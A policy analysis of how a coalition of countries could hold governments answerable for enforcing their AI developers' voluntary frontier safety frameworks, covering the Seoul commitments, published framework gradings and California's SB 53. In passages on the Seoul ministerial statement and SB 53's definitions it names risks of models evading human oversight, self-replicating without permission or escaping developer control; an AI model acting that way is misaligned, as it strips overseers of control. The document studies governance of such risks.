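# Making countries answerable for their companies' voluntary AI safety frameworks

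## Safety frameworks, home countries and coalition entry conditions

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, explain chemistry and carry out tasks on a computer. Sixteen companies adopted a similar definition in May 2024, when they signed voluntary safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This standard rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is no longer there.

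A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do about them. METR, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models, introduced the idea of such frameworks. Companies began to publish them in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act or do AI research with little human help.

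Frameworks work by setting thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, calls the resulting rules "if-then commitments", under which the developer takes a certain step if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

### One threshold, its test and its safeguard

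OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what the same person could have got from the tools of 2021.

One way to test for this is an uplift trial. Researchers give one group of novices access to the model, give a comparison group no access, and measure how much better the first group does at a relevant task. METR reports that Anthropic used such trials when it evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers also ask the model questions written by biologists and compare its answers with those of experts.

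Under OpenAI's framework, the company can't deploy a model that crosses the "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must also have security controls during development, because anyone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would get the dangerous ability without the safeguards. If a model crosses the higher "Critical" threshold, the company must have safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

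The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, though it conceded that the science of testing was too young to do this for every risk. OpenAI's threshold falls short of that recommendation, because two competent evaluators could read the same trial results and disagree about whether the uplift was "meaningful", and the company decides which reading to accept. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Those developers chose to be cautious, but once a law requires a company to follow its framework, a regulator or a court may have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, against the company's wishes.

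Frameworks also differ in how much they commit companies to do. By METR's count, nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A law that only required each company to follow its own framework would therefore have left four companies with no rule on halting development.

### A promise, a law and a promise about a law

Discussions of "binding" safety frameworks often run together three different things.

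A company makes its promise to the public and can change it. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, describes such voluntary promises more bluntly: "Commitments are revised unilaterally."

A domestic law can turn the company's promise into a duty. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A rule like this is an own-framework duty, meaning a legal duty on a developer to comply with the safety framework it wrote itself. (The EU has gone about it differently, with a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to meet binding duties under its AI Act.)

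A country's promise to other countries is about its law. Canada, for example, would promise that its law requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks and that a Canadian authority enforces that duty. It would not promise that any particular model is safe or that every Canadian developer will comply.

Put in order, these make a chain with four links:

1. A company writes a safety framework.
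2. A domestic law binds the company to it.
3. A public authority enforces that law.
4. A coalition of countries holds the country to account for having the law and using it.

"Coalition" here means a group of countries that cooperate on advanced AI and decide whom to admit. An entry condition is something a country must have done, or committed to doing, before the coalition admits it. If the coalition requires a law already in force, it can check for that law before admitting the country. Accepting a commitment instead lets countries join sooner, but the coalition then has to press them to fulfill it after they join.

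If a company's framework contains no real commitments, the law has nothing to enforce. If the authority cannot find out what happened inside the company, it can seldom enforce the law, and the coalition has no good way of telling a compliant country from a negligent one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because the frameworks are new, companies publish little, and no standard external audit exists.

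### What "answerable" could mean

Suppose Canada has joined such a coalition, and a Canadian developer releases a model without the safeguards its framework requires. There are at least three possible answers to what Canada would owe the other members, and some are much more burdensome than others.

Canada might owe the other members only the existence of the law. It would then be in breach only if it failed to pass the law or later repealed it, not because of the developer's lapse. The other members could check this simply by reading the statute, but a government could pass the law, never apply it and remain in good standing.

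Canada might also owe them enforcement. Whether it met that duty would depend on what the Canadian authority did once it knew, or should have known, about the release, such as whether it investigated, demanded documents or imposed a penalty. This is harder to judge, because authorities have limited staff and may have good reasons to drop a case. As precedents, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and to the international organizations for civil aviation and shipping. These bodies monitor whether countries have adopted the recommended rules, and in some cases also check whether the countries enforce them.

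Alternatively, Canada might have to pay for the harm, whatever its authority had done. If the model helped someone attack a hospital network in Norway, for example, Canada would compensate Norway. Governments have strong reasons to resist this. The harm could be enormous, a third party would usually have caused it directly, and someone would have to prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented it.

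The middle reading seems best. A bare duty to legislate is too easy to satisfy, and a duty to pay would probably keep out the countries whose developers matter most. But the middle reading is also the only one that requires the coalition to examine a member's administration, and it will be only as good as the evidence the member's authority collects.

### Home country and market country

A developer's home country is the country where it has its headquarters, in line with the Seoul commitments' definition of "home government". A market country is any country, or the EU, where a developer's models are offered, wherever the developer is based.

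Anthropic's home country is the United States. France is a market country for it, as is the EU as a whole. An episode in June 2026 showed that a home country can cut off access to a company's models with one order, while a market country may only be able to ask for access. The US government issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on June 12 the company took them offline to comply, though it said it did not think the government's concern warranted the step. At the G7 summit a few days later, President Macron of France pleaded with the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

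Market countries can refuse to let a company sell to their citizens unless it meets their rules, and a refusal by a large market such as the EU can be expensive for the company. But this power applies only to sales, and some of the most important promises in safety frameworks concern what happens before any sale, such as OpenAI's safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model or the protection of model weights against theft. If a company trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally, a market country has little leverage, whereas the home country has jurisdiction over the company's offices, staff and directors.

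An entry condition that requires each country to bind the developers based there would cover those developers most fully, but only if their home countries join. A condition that requires members to bind every developer selling in their territory would also cover companies from countries that stay outside, though less fully. Under the Seoul text, a company's thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party", and a coalition agreement could be one of those.

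### Why a coalition might want the condition

The simplest reason is that a company can take back a voluntary promise, even at the worst moment, when a model has just crossed a threshold and the promised safeguard has become expensive. An own-framework duty makes it harder for the company to ignore its framework, but may not stop the company from rewriting it. If the law lets a developer replace its framework whenever it likes, the developer can still revoke the promise, though with more paperwork. If the law forbids changes, the developer may be stuck with tests that no longer make sense. Any serious version of the condition therefore has to include rules on amendments.

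The other reason is competition. Suppose two countries have one developer each, and both developers' frameworks call for three months of extra work before a risky release. If only one country enforces the wait, its developer loses customers to the other for three months, so each government has an incentive to be lenient with its own company. If both countries enforce the wait, neither developer falls behind the other. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* argues more generally that international institutions may have to support and monitor compliance where countries have incentives to undercut each other's regulatory commitments.

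The argument works only among countries that take part. If a third developer is based outside the coalition, both members' developers can lose customers to it, and the members are again tempted to be lenient. Market-country rules can partly solve this by imposing the same wait on the outside developer's sales inside the coalition.

### Why a country might refuse

The entry condition burdens some countries far more than others. A country with no frontier developer can easily pass a law requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks, since the law may not apply to any company there. A country with several leading developers takes on all the inspections, disputes and delays. A coalition could therefore gain many members without frontier developers and appear to bind more companies than it does.

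Some governments also object to the regulation itself. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance complained of "excessive regulation" in Europe (Jackson, 2025, *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*). The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration, with the British government citing concerns about national security and "global governance". The declaration was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had little to do with safety frameworks, so the refusals are weak evidence about this condition. Still, governments that would not sign a non-binding declaration are unlikely to find a demand for legislation easier to accept.

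A more interesting objection comes from countries that accept the aim but want another method. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed in November 2026 that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). She has a point, because a country might write detailed safety rules itself, or require a licence for every frontier model, and so be stricter than California without having a law that mentions companies' own frameworks. An entry condition applied literally would exclude that country but admit one that had such a law and whose developers had written themselves undemanding frameworks. The coalition could fix this by accepting equivalent laws, but that would lead to long arguments over which laws are equivalent.

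### Whether any coalition does this already

A search up to November 2026 found no coalition that admits countries only if their law makes safety frameworks binding. The search did not cover the membership rules of every international body that deals with AI, so it may have missed one. Six countries and ten companies signed the newest joint declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

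The closest proposal is an older one by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023). *International Governance of Civilian AI* suggested that countries set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, rather than firms or AI projects, for compliance with international oversight standards. Under this proposal, participating countries could enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. A coalition's entry condition needs a comparable incentive, such as trade, access to models or shared intelligence on threats, because a country will not change its law to join a group that offers it nothing.

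Trager and colleagues proposed measuring each country against internationally agreed standards. An entry condition built on safety frameworks would instead require each country to hold its developers to frameworks they wrote themselves, so two countries could pass identical laws, enforce them equally well, and still hold their companies to very different levels of safety.

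## What companies promised in Seoul and what they delivered

All signatories of the Seoul commitments were supposed to write their frameworks to the same eight-paragraph specification. If they had, frameworks from different countries would at least cover the same topics, and a coalition would have less reason to worry that identical laws bind companies to very different requirements. But much of the specification is loose, and as of December 2025, eight of the twenty eventual signatories had still not published the kind of framework they had promised.

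### The eight paragraphs

The companies promised to follow the eight paragraphs and to publish a safety framework showing how they had done so before the next AI summit, in France. They called the commitments "voluntary" in the opening sentence, as AGORA's copy shows.

In paragraph I, the companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life. The promise is firm for the period before deployment, but before and during training it holds only "as appropriate", as does the promise to consider evaluations by outsiders. The companies did not define "deploying". According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, OpenAI disclosed that external testers had finished only after a period of "broad internal use". OpenAI may have run its own tests earlier, and it can say that it had not yet deployed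 the model. Someone worried about theft or misuse by insiders would count broad use by staff as deployment.

In paragraph II, the companies promised to set out thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, to check whether a model had passed them, and to monitor how close it was. They added in a closing note that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The text doesn't qualify these promises with "as appropriate", but each company chooses its own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes two American companies that chose very differently. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both are compatible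 with paragraph II, although OpenAI's dollar figure is more than a hundred times higher.

Paragraph III obliges a company to explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights. In Paragraph IV, the strongest promise in the document, companies commit to develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the remaining risk stays below their thresholds, and "in the extreme" to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that ensures preventing emergencies takes precedence over commercial pressure. That seems too generous, because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the remaining risk, which gives it a good deal of control over whether the promise ever applies.

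In paragraph V the companies promised to keep investing in their ability to carry out paragraphs I to IV. They named no amount and no measure of progress, so showing that a company had broken this promise would be almost impossible. In paragraph VI they promised to adhere to the first five paragraphs and to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work. The heading above paragraph VI describes the companies as "accountable", but the accountability is internal, and no outside body has the job of hearing complaints.

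In paragraph VII, companies promise to publish information about how they are carrying out the commitments, unless they judge that doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their risks, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

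A clause that applies to all eight paragraphs lets companies' approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, eight of them published after Seoul. Frequent revision doesn't breach the commitments and may be a good sign in a young field. It becomes a problem when a company doesn't give adequate reasons, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

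### What the text asks of home governments

Home governments appear in the text mainly in three places. Companies should take these governments' input when setting thresholds, align the thresholds with international agreements the governments are party to, and give the governments more detailed information than the companies can publish.

The promises on input and information both apply only "as appropriate", as judged by the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. It may still tell the US government a great deal, but a government relying on the Seoul text could not require it to share this information.

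The alignment clause is more interesting for a coalition because it lacks the qualifier "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere, a Canadian signatory, left the risk of a model replicating itself out of its framework on the grounds that studies of how likely this is are still too immature. Suppose Canada joined a coalition whose members had agreed on a threshold for self-replication. Cohere's thresholds "should" then align with the coalition's, so Cohere would add one for self-replication. Under its other Seoul promises, it would test its models against the new threshold and hold back any model whose risk it could not bring below it. By joining, Canada would have changed what a private company tests for without passing a law.

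Yet Cohere would break no law if it did nothing. Only governments would be parties to the coalition's agreement, so it would create duties for Canada but not for Cohere. The Seoul text does address Cohere, but it is voluntary. Cohere would also decide for itself whether the agreement was "relevant" and what aligning with it involved. A company whose threshold was stricter than the coalition's might even argue that alignment allowed it to loosen that threshold.

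A law requiring companies to follow their own frameworks would not solve this alone. If Canada had such a law, a court would apply Cohere's framework, which has no threshold for self-replication, and would have no reason to enforce the Seoul text. The coalition would also have to ask its members to legislate what every framework must contain, including the agreed thresholds.

Another gap is that the clause depends on where a company has its headquarters. If France, Japan and Canada agreed on thresholds, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no reason under the Seoul text to adopt them, however much they sold in those countries, because the United States would not be a party to the agreement.

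### The thresholds that governments said they would develop

The alignment clause matters only if governments first reach an agreement. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative announced plans to do so by signing the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China took part in the AI Seoul Summit but did not sign the statement.

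The ministers wrote that they planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The UK government put this more strongly in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". In it, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would collaborate on thresholds "where risks become severe".

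The ministers said they were worried that models could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and that models could evade human oversight, including by replicating themselves without permission. Cohere's framework leaves out a risk that the Canadian government recognized as potentially severe when it signed the ministers' statement. Neither Seoul text requires anyone to resolve the difference.

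The ministers also recognized their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and a growing role in promoting credible external evaluations of models developed there. This was the closest governments came in Seoul to accepting responsibility for their companies. But they did not commit to passing laws, and they set no date for establishing the frameworks.

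The Paris summit produced no agreed thresholds. Even some people who cared about frontier risks had other priorities for the meeting. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published beforehand by the AI governance research centre GovAI, suggested that the most crucial goal was perhaps to secure the future of the summit series.

The signatories do not appear to have published shared thresholds since then either. When the Future of Life Institute compared company practice with outside standards in 2026, it used the EU's Code of Practice, the laws of three US states and Chinese regulation. This is only indirect evidence, but the institute would probably have included a list of thresholds endorsed by 27 governments if one existed.

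In Seoul, the ministers cited the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, but neither treaty specifies how much help a model may give a would-be weapon maker before its developer has to stop. So for now, a company can follow the alignment clause without changing any of its thresholds.

### How many companies published a framework

The companies' deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Four companies joined the original sixteen, and the UK government added the new signatories to its official list only three days before the deadline.

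An early-2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, includes eleven of the twenty signatories. Ten were among the original sixteen, and the other, Magic, signed later. xAI had published only a draft, so a strict count would be nine of the original sixteen, or ten of all twenty. The copy has no exact date, so it could include a company that published a few days late.

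Little changed in the rest of the year. By December 2025, METR's list had grown to twelve companies because NVIDIA had published a framework. xAI had also replaced its draft with a final version. None of the original signatories missing from the earlier list appeared on the new one.

Six of the remaining eight had published nothing that METR could list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR lists both separately from the companies that kept the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that the eight include all three Chinese signatories, but they also include companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

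Evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026 shows that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published frameworks. The December count may be out of date for the other six companies. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give one to the EU's AI Office.

These companies show why only requiring developers to follow their own frameworks would be a poor entry condition. A company without a framework would have nothing to follow, and would be better off than a competitor that had written a demanding one. The law also has to require developers to write a framework.

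Publishing a framework was also only part of the promise. Shortly after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a civil-society group, checked the companies against every component of the commitments and found that most had fallen short on at least one. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Meta had published a framework on time, so a coalition that only counted published frameworks would have marked it as compliant.

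### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, have done the most detailed grading. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is in charge (governance). A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the framework meets the highest possible standard. Phrases like "we may consider" earn less than "we will". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

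The median company scored 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any competitor had written on each criterion.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are more recent. The institute gave seven experts evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and asked them for grades from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each expert decided which indicators mattered most, and not every expert graded every area. The institute then averaged the grades.

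| Company | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Future of Life Institute, 2026: grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | not graded |
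| Cohere | 8% | not graded |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | no framework | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F |
| Mistral | no framework | F |

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark, and some of their criteria go well beyond the Seoul text, such as stating how probable a harm may be before the company considers it unacceptable. A company could do everything it promised in Seoul and still score badly, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises.

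On the criteria that do overlap with the commitments, though, the results are not reassuring. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on giving their thresholds in numbers, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, for example a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. These results are hard to reconcile with the companies' own statement that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

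No company scored above 50% for its policy on stopping development when safeguards are inadequate. xAI was one of four that reached 50%, and its framework provides only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are material and unjustifiable. In Seoul, it had promised outright not to develop or deploy such a model. If companies were legally required to follow their own frameworks, a regulator would enforce the weaker wording.

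The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute had similar complaints. They found that companies still rarely gave numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leadership could override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI had not defined who makes decisions. They also criticized the leading companies for softening earlier promises to pause. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already noted that xAI had numerical thresholds but did not specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards, even though companies promise in paragraph IV to have "explicit processes" for that situation.

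The agreement between the two gradings is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts did the scoring, so the two organizations could easily have overlooked the same problems. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third in the ranking. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's score with some caution. They also graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

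The letter grades have a different weakness because they measure more than the frameworks. Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments and has no published framework, yet it received a D-, partly because it has a dedicated safety team. Mistral signed and received an F. A coalition could not use these grades to decide whether a country's companies had adequate frameworks, but it could draw on the individual criteria when drafting minimum requirements for what frameworks contain. One such criterion is whether a framework states who can stop a release.

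### Whether companies follow their frameworks

Both gradings mostly concern what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and took them at face value, so their scores may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one with a good document. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn a high mark for a clear threshold that it had set too high to catch anything.

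Most information about whether companies follow their frameworks comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had fully implemented most of the policies in their frameworks. The institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs, more than a year after the Seoul deadline. xAI did not answer the institute's survey. The institute could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

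Outsiders can occasionally see a breach. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports a model's test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to share such results. Outsiders could spot the omission because the model card would have been public.

Testing is harder to judge. The most direct way to check a model against OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is an uplift trial, but the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the flagship models it examined. The companies may have had other good evidence, and they had not promised in Seoul to use this method. But a regulator checking whether one of these models had crossed the threshold would have to rely on less direct tests.

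The companies promised in Seoul to protect model weights with robust security controls, but outsiders can see less of their work on this promise than on any other. The institute did not try to assess how well companies secure their weights because they rarely disclose this. To judge whether companies kept the promise, the other members of a coalition would depend almost entirely on what the home country's authority had the power to inspect.

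## California's legal duty to follow one's own framework

California's attorney general polices safety frameworks under SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily by then, but the California Legislature wrote in the opening findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

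Section 22757.12(a) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and prominently publish a framework for their frontier models. The duty to write a framework covers large developers that never produced one. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. The law doesn't define "implement" or "comply with", but on a natural reading a company implements its framework by setting up the staff and procedures, and complies by following the procedures for each model. On that reading, a company that set up a testing team but let one model skip the tests would have implemented its framework but not complied with it.

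Two summaries of the bill leave out the words "comply with". The official digest at the top of the bill mentions only writing, implementing and publishing a framework, and the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mentions only implementing and publishing one. But the binding text includes the words, and the penalty section separately lists a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Anyone checking for a coalition whether a country's law requires developers to follow their own frameworks would need to read the operative sections.

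### Which developers the duty covers

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations per second, would need almost four months to perform that many. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, so it can have duties before the model is finished.

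The framework duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would not face SB 53's fines.

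The revenue test exempts start-ups, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A well-funded laboratory could spend billions of dollars training a very capable model, sell nothing, and use the model only internally. SB 53 would not require it to write a framework, and market countries would have little leverage over it either. A coalition that copied California's definition would have the same gap unless it added an alternative test, such as spending on computing.

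The definitions don't refer to where a developer is headquartered or trains its models. As written, the law covers a French or Chinese developer with enough computing power and revenue, though California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices, assets or customers there.

Outsiders also can't easily measure how much computing went into a model, so they may not know whether the law covers it. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

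### The ten matters

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices
2. defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
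5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight

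SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the Seoul commitments, which left "deploying" undefined. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. That definition excludes use by the company's own staff, but items 4 and 10 cover it. A company whose staff worked with a powerful model for months before launch would have to explain in its framework how it handled the risk.

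The word "approaches" makes the duty weak. A company must describe its thresholds and safeguards, but it decides where the thresholds lie, and the safeguards don't have to achieve any particular level of protection. A framework can omit a rule on halting development, because that isn't one of the ten matters it must cover. A company might even try writing that its approach to third-party assessment is not to use it.

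A court might not accept that. The law requires courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, and it penalizes a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". The attorney general could argue that a few generalities under each heading don't describe an approach. He would probably win against a framework that was almost empty. He would have little basis for a case against one that was detailed but lenient, because the law sets no standard for how strict a framework should be.

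The firmest minimum content is in the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
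- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A framework has to address risks of this size. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties, so a framework that covered only severe harm would not be enough in California. OpenAI also needs procedures for a risk that might kill sixty people, though it still decides what those procedures are.

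### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need the attorney general's approval. The law sets no standard for the justification, so a company that loosened a threshold could meet the requirement by writing that its competitors had done the same.

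The 30-day deadline also leaves unclear which version of a framework binds a company before it publishes a change. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to drop a promised test, releases a model on 5 March without running it, and publishes its new framework on 30 March. It has met the deadline, and it would claim that the new version already applied on 5 March. The attorney general could answer that the law refers to a single framework, which the company must both publish and comply with, so the published version bound it until it posted another. He could add that the company misled the public by leaving the old version online while following a different one.

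The attorney general's reading makes more sense, because the company's reading would let a developer excuse almost any breach by saying it had changed its mind shortly beforehand. But the law's text doesn't settle the matter. A country copying SB 53 could avoid the argument by providing that a change to a framework takes effect only some time after publication.

### What the public and the authorities get to know

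A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarize the risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, their results, how far third parties were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Readers can then compare the framework with what the company reports doing for that model. The company may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

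The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for models it uses internally. It does this every three months unless it notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

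A ban on false statements backs up these disclosures. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. A statement is exempt only if the developer both made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it at the time. An executive who sincerely but carelessly told the public that the company had finished its tests could therefore still have broken the law.

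Other governments would see only part of this information. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. From 2027 the office will produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated incident information. If the United States joined a coalition, the other members could learn from this report roughly how many incidents had occurred, but not which companies were responsible or whether they had followed their frameworks.

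Developers can meet some of these duties by following federal rules instead. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will use the federal route then counts as complying with "this section", which is section 22757.13, on incident reporting. The own-framework duty is in section 22757.12, so following a federal reporting rule would not release a company from its framework. (A federal law that pre-empted SB 53 would be a different matter.)

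A challenge under the US Constitution could also weaken the disclosure rules. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is suing over another California law, AB 2013, arguing that its requirement for AI companies to publish summaries of their training data violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that an appeals court ruling could affect transparency laws much more widely. SB 53's duty to comply with a framework might outlast its duty to publish one, because compliance concerns conduct more than speech and the law is severable, meaning that the rest survives if a court strikes down one part. But then only insiders could tell whether a company was following its framework.

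### Who can report a breach and who can sue

SB 53 does not authorize inspections of a developer's offices or records, so employees may be the best source of evidence. A developer may not stop a "covered employee" from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of SB 53, or retaliate against one who does. A breach of the developer's own framework counts as a violation. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the breach happened, and doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger.

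Employees who suffer retaliation can sue the company and may recover their legal fees, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. If an employee proves that reporting contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

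But SB 53 defines "covered employees" as only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biologist on the testing team would qualify, while a sales manager who read an email about a cancelled test probably would not. California's general whistleblower law still applies to everyone else, but its protection is weaker in some respects.

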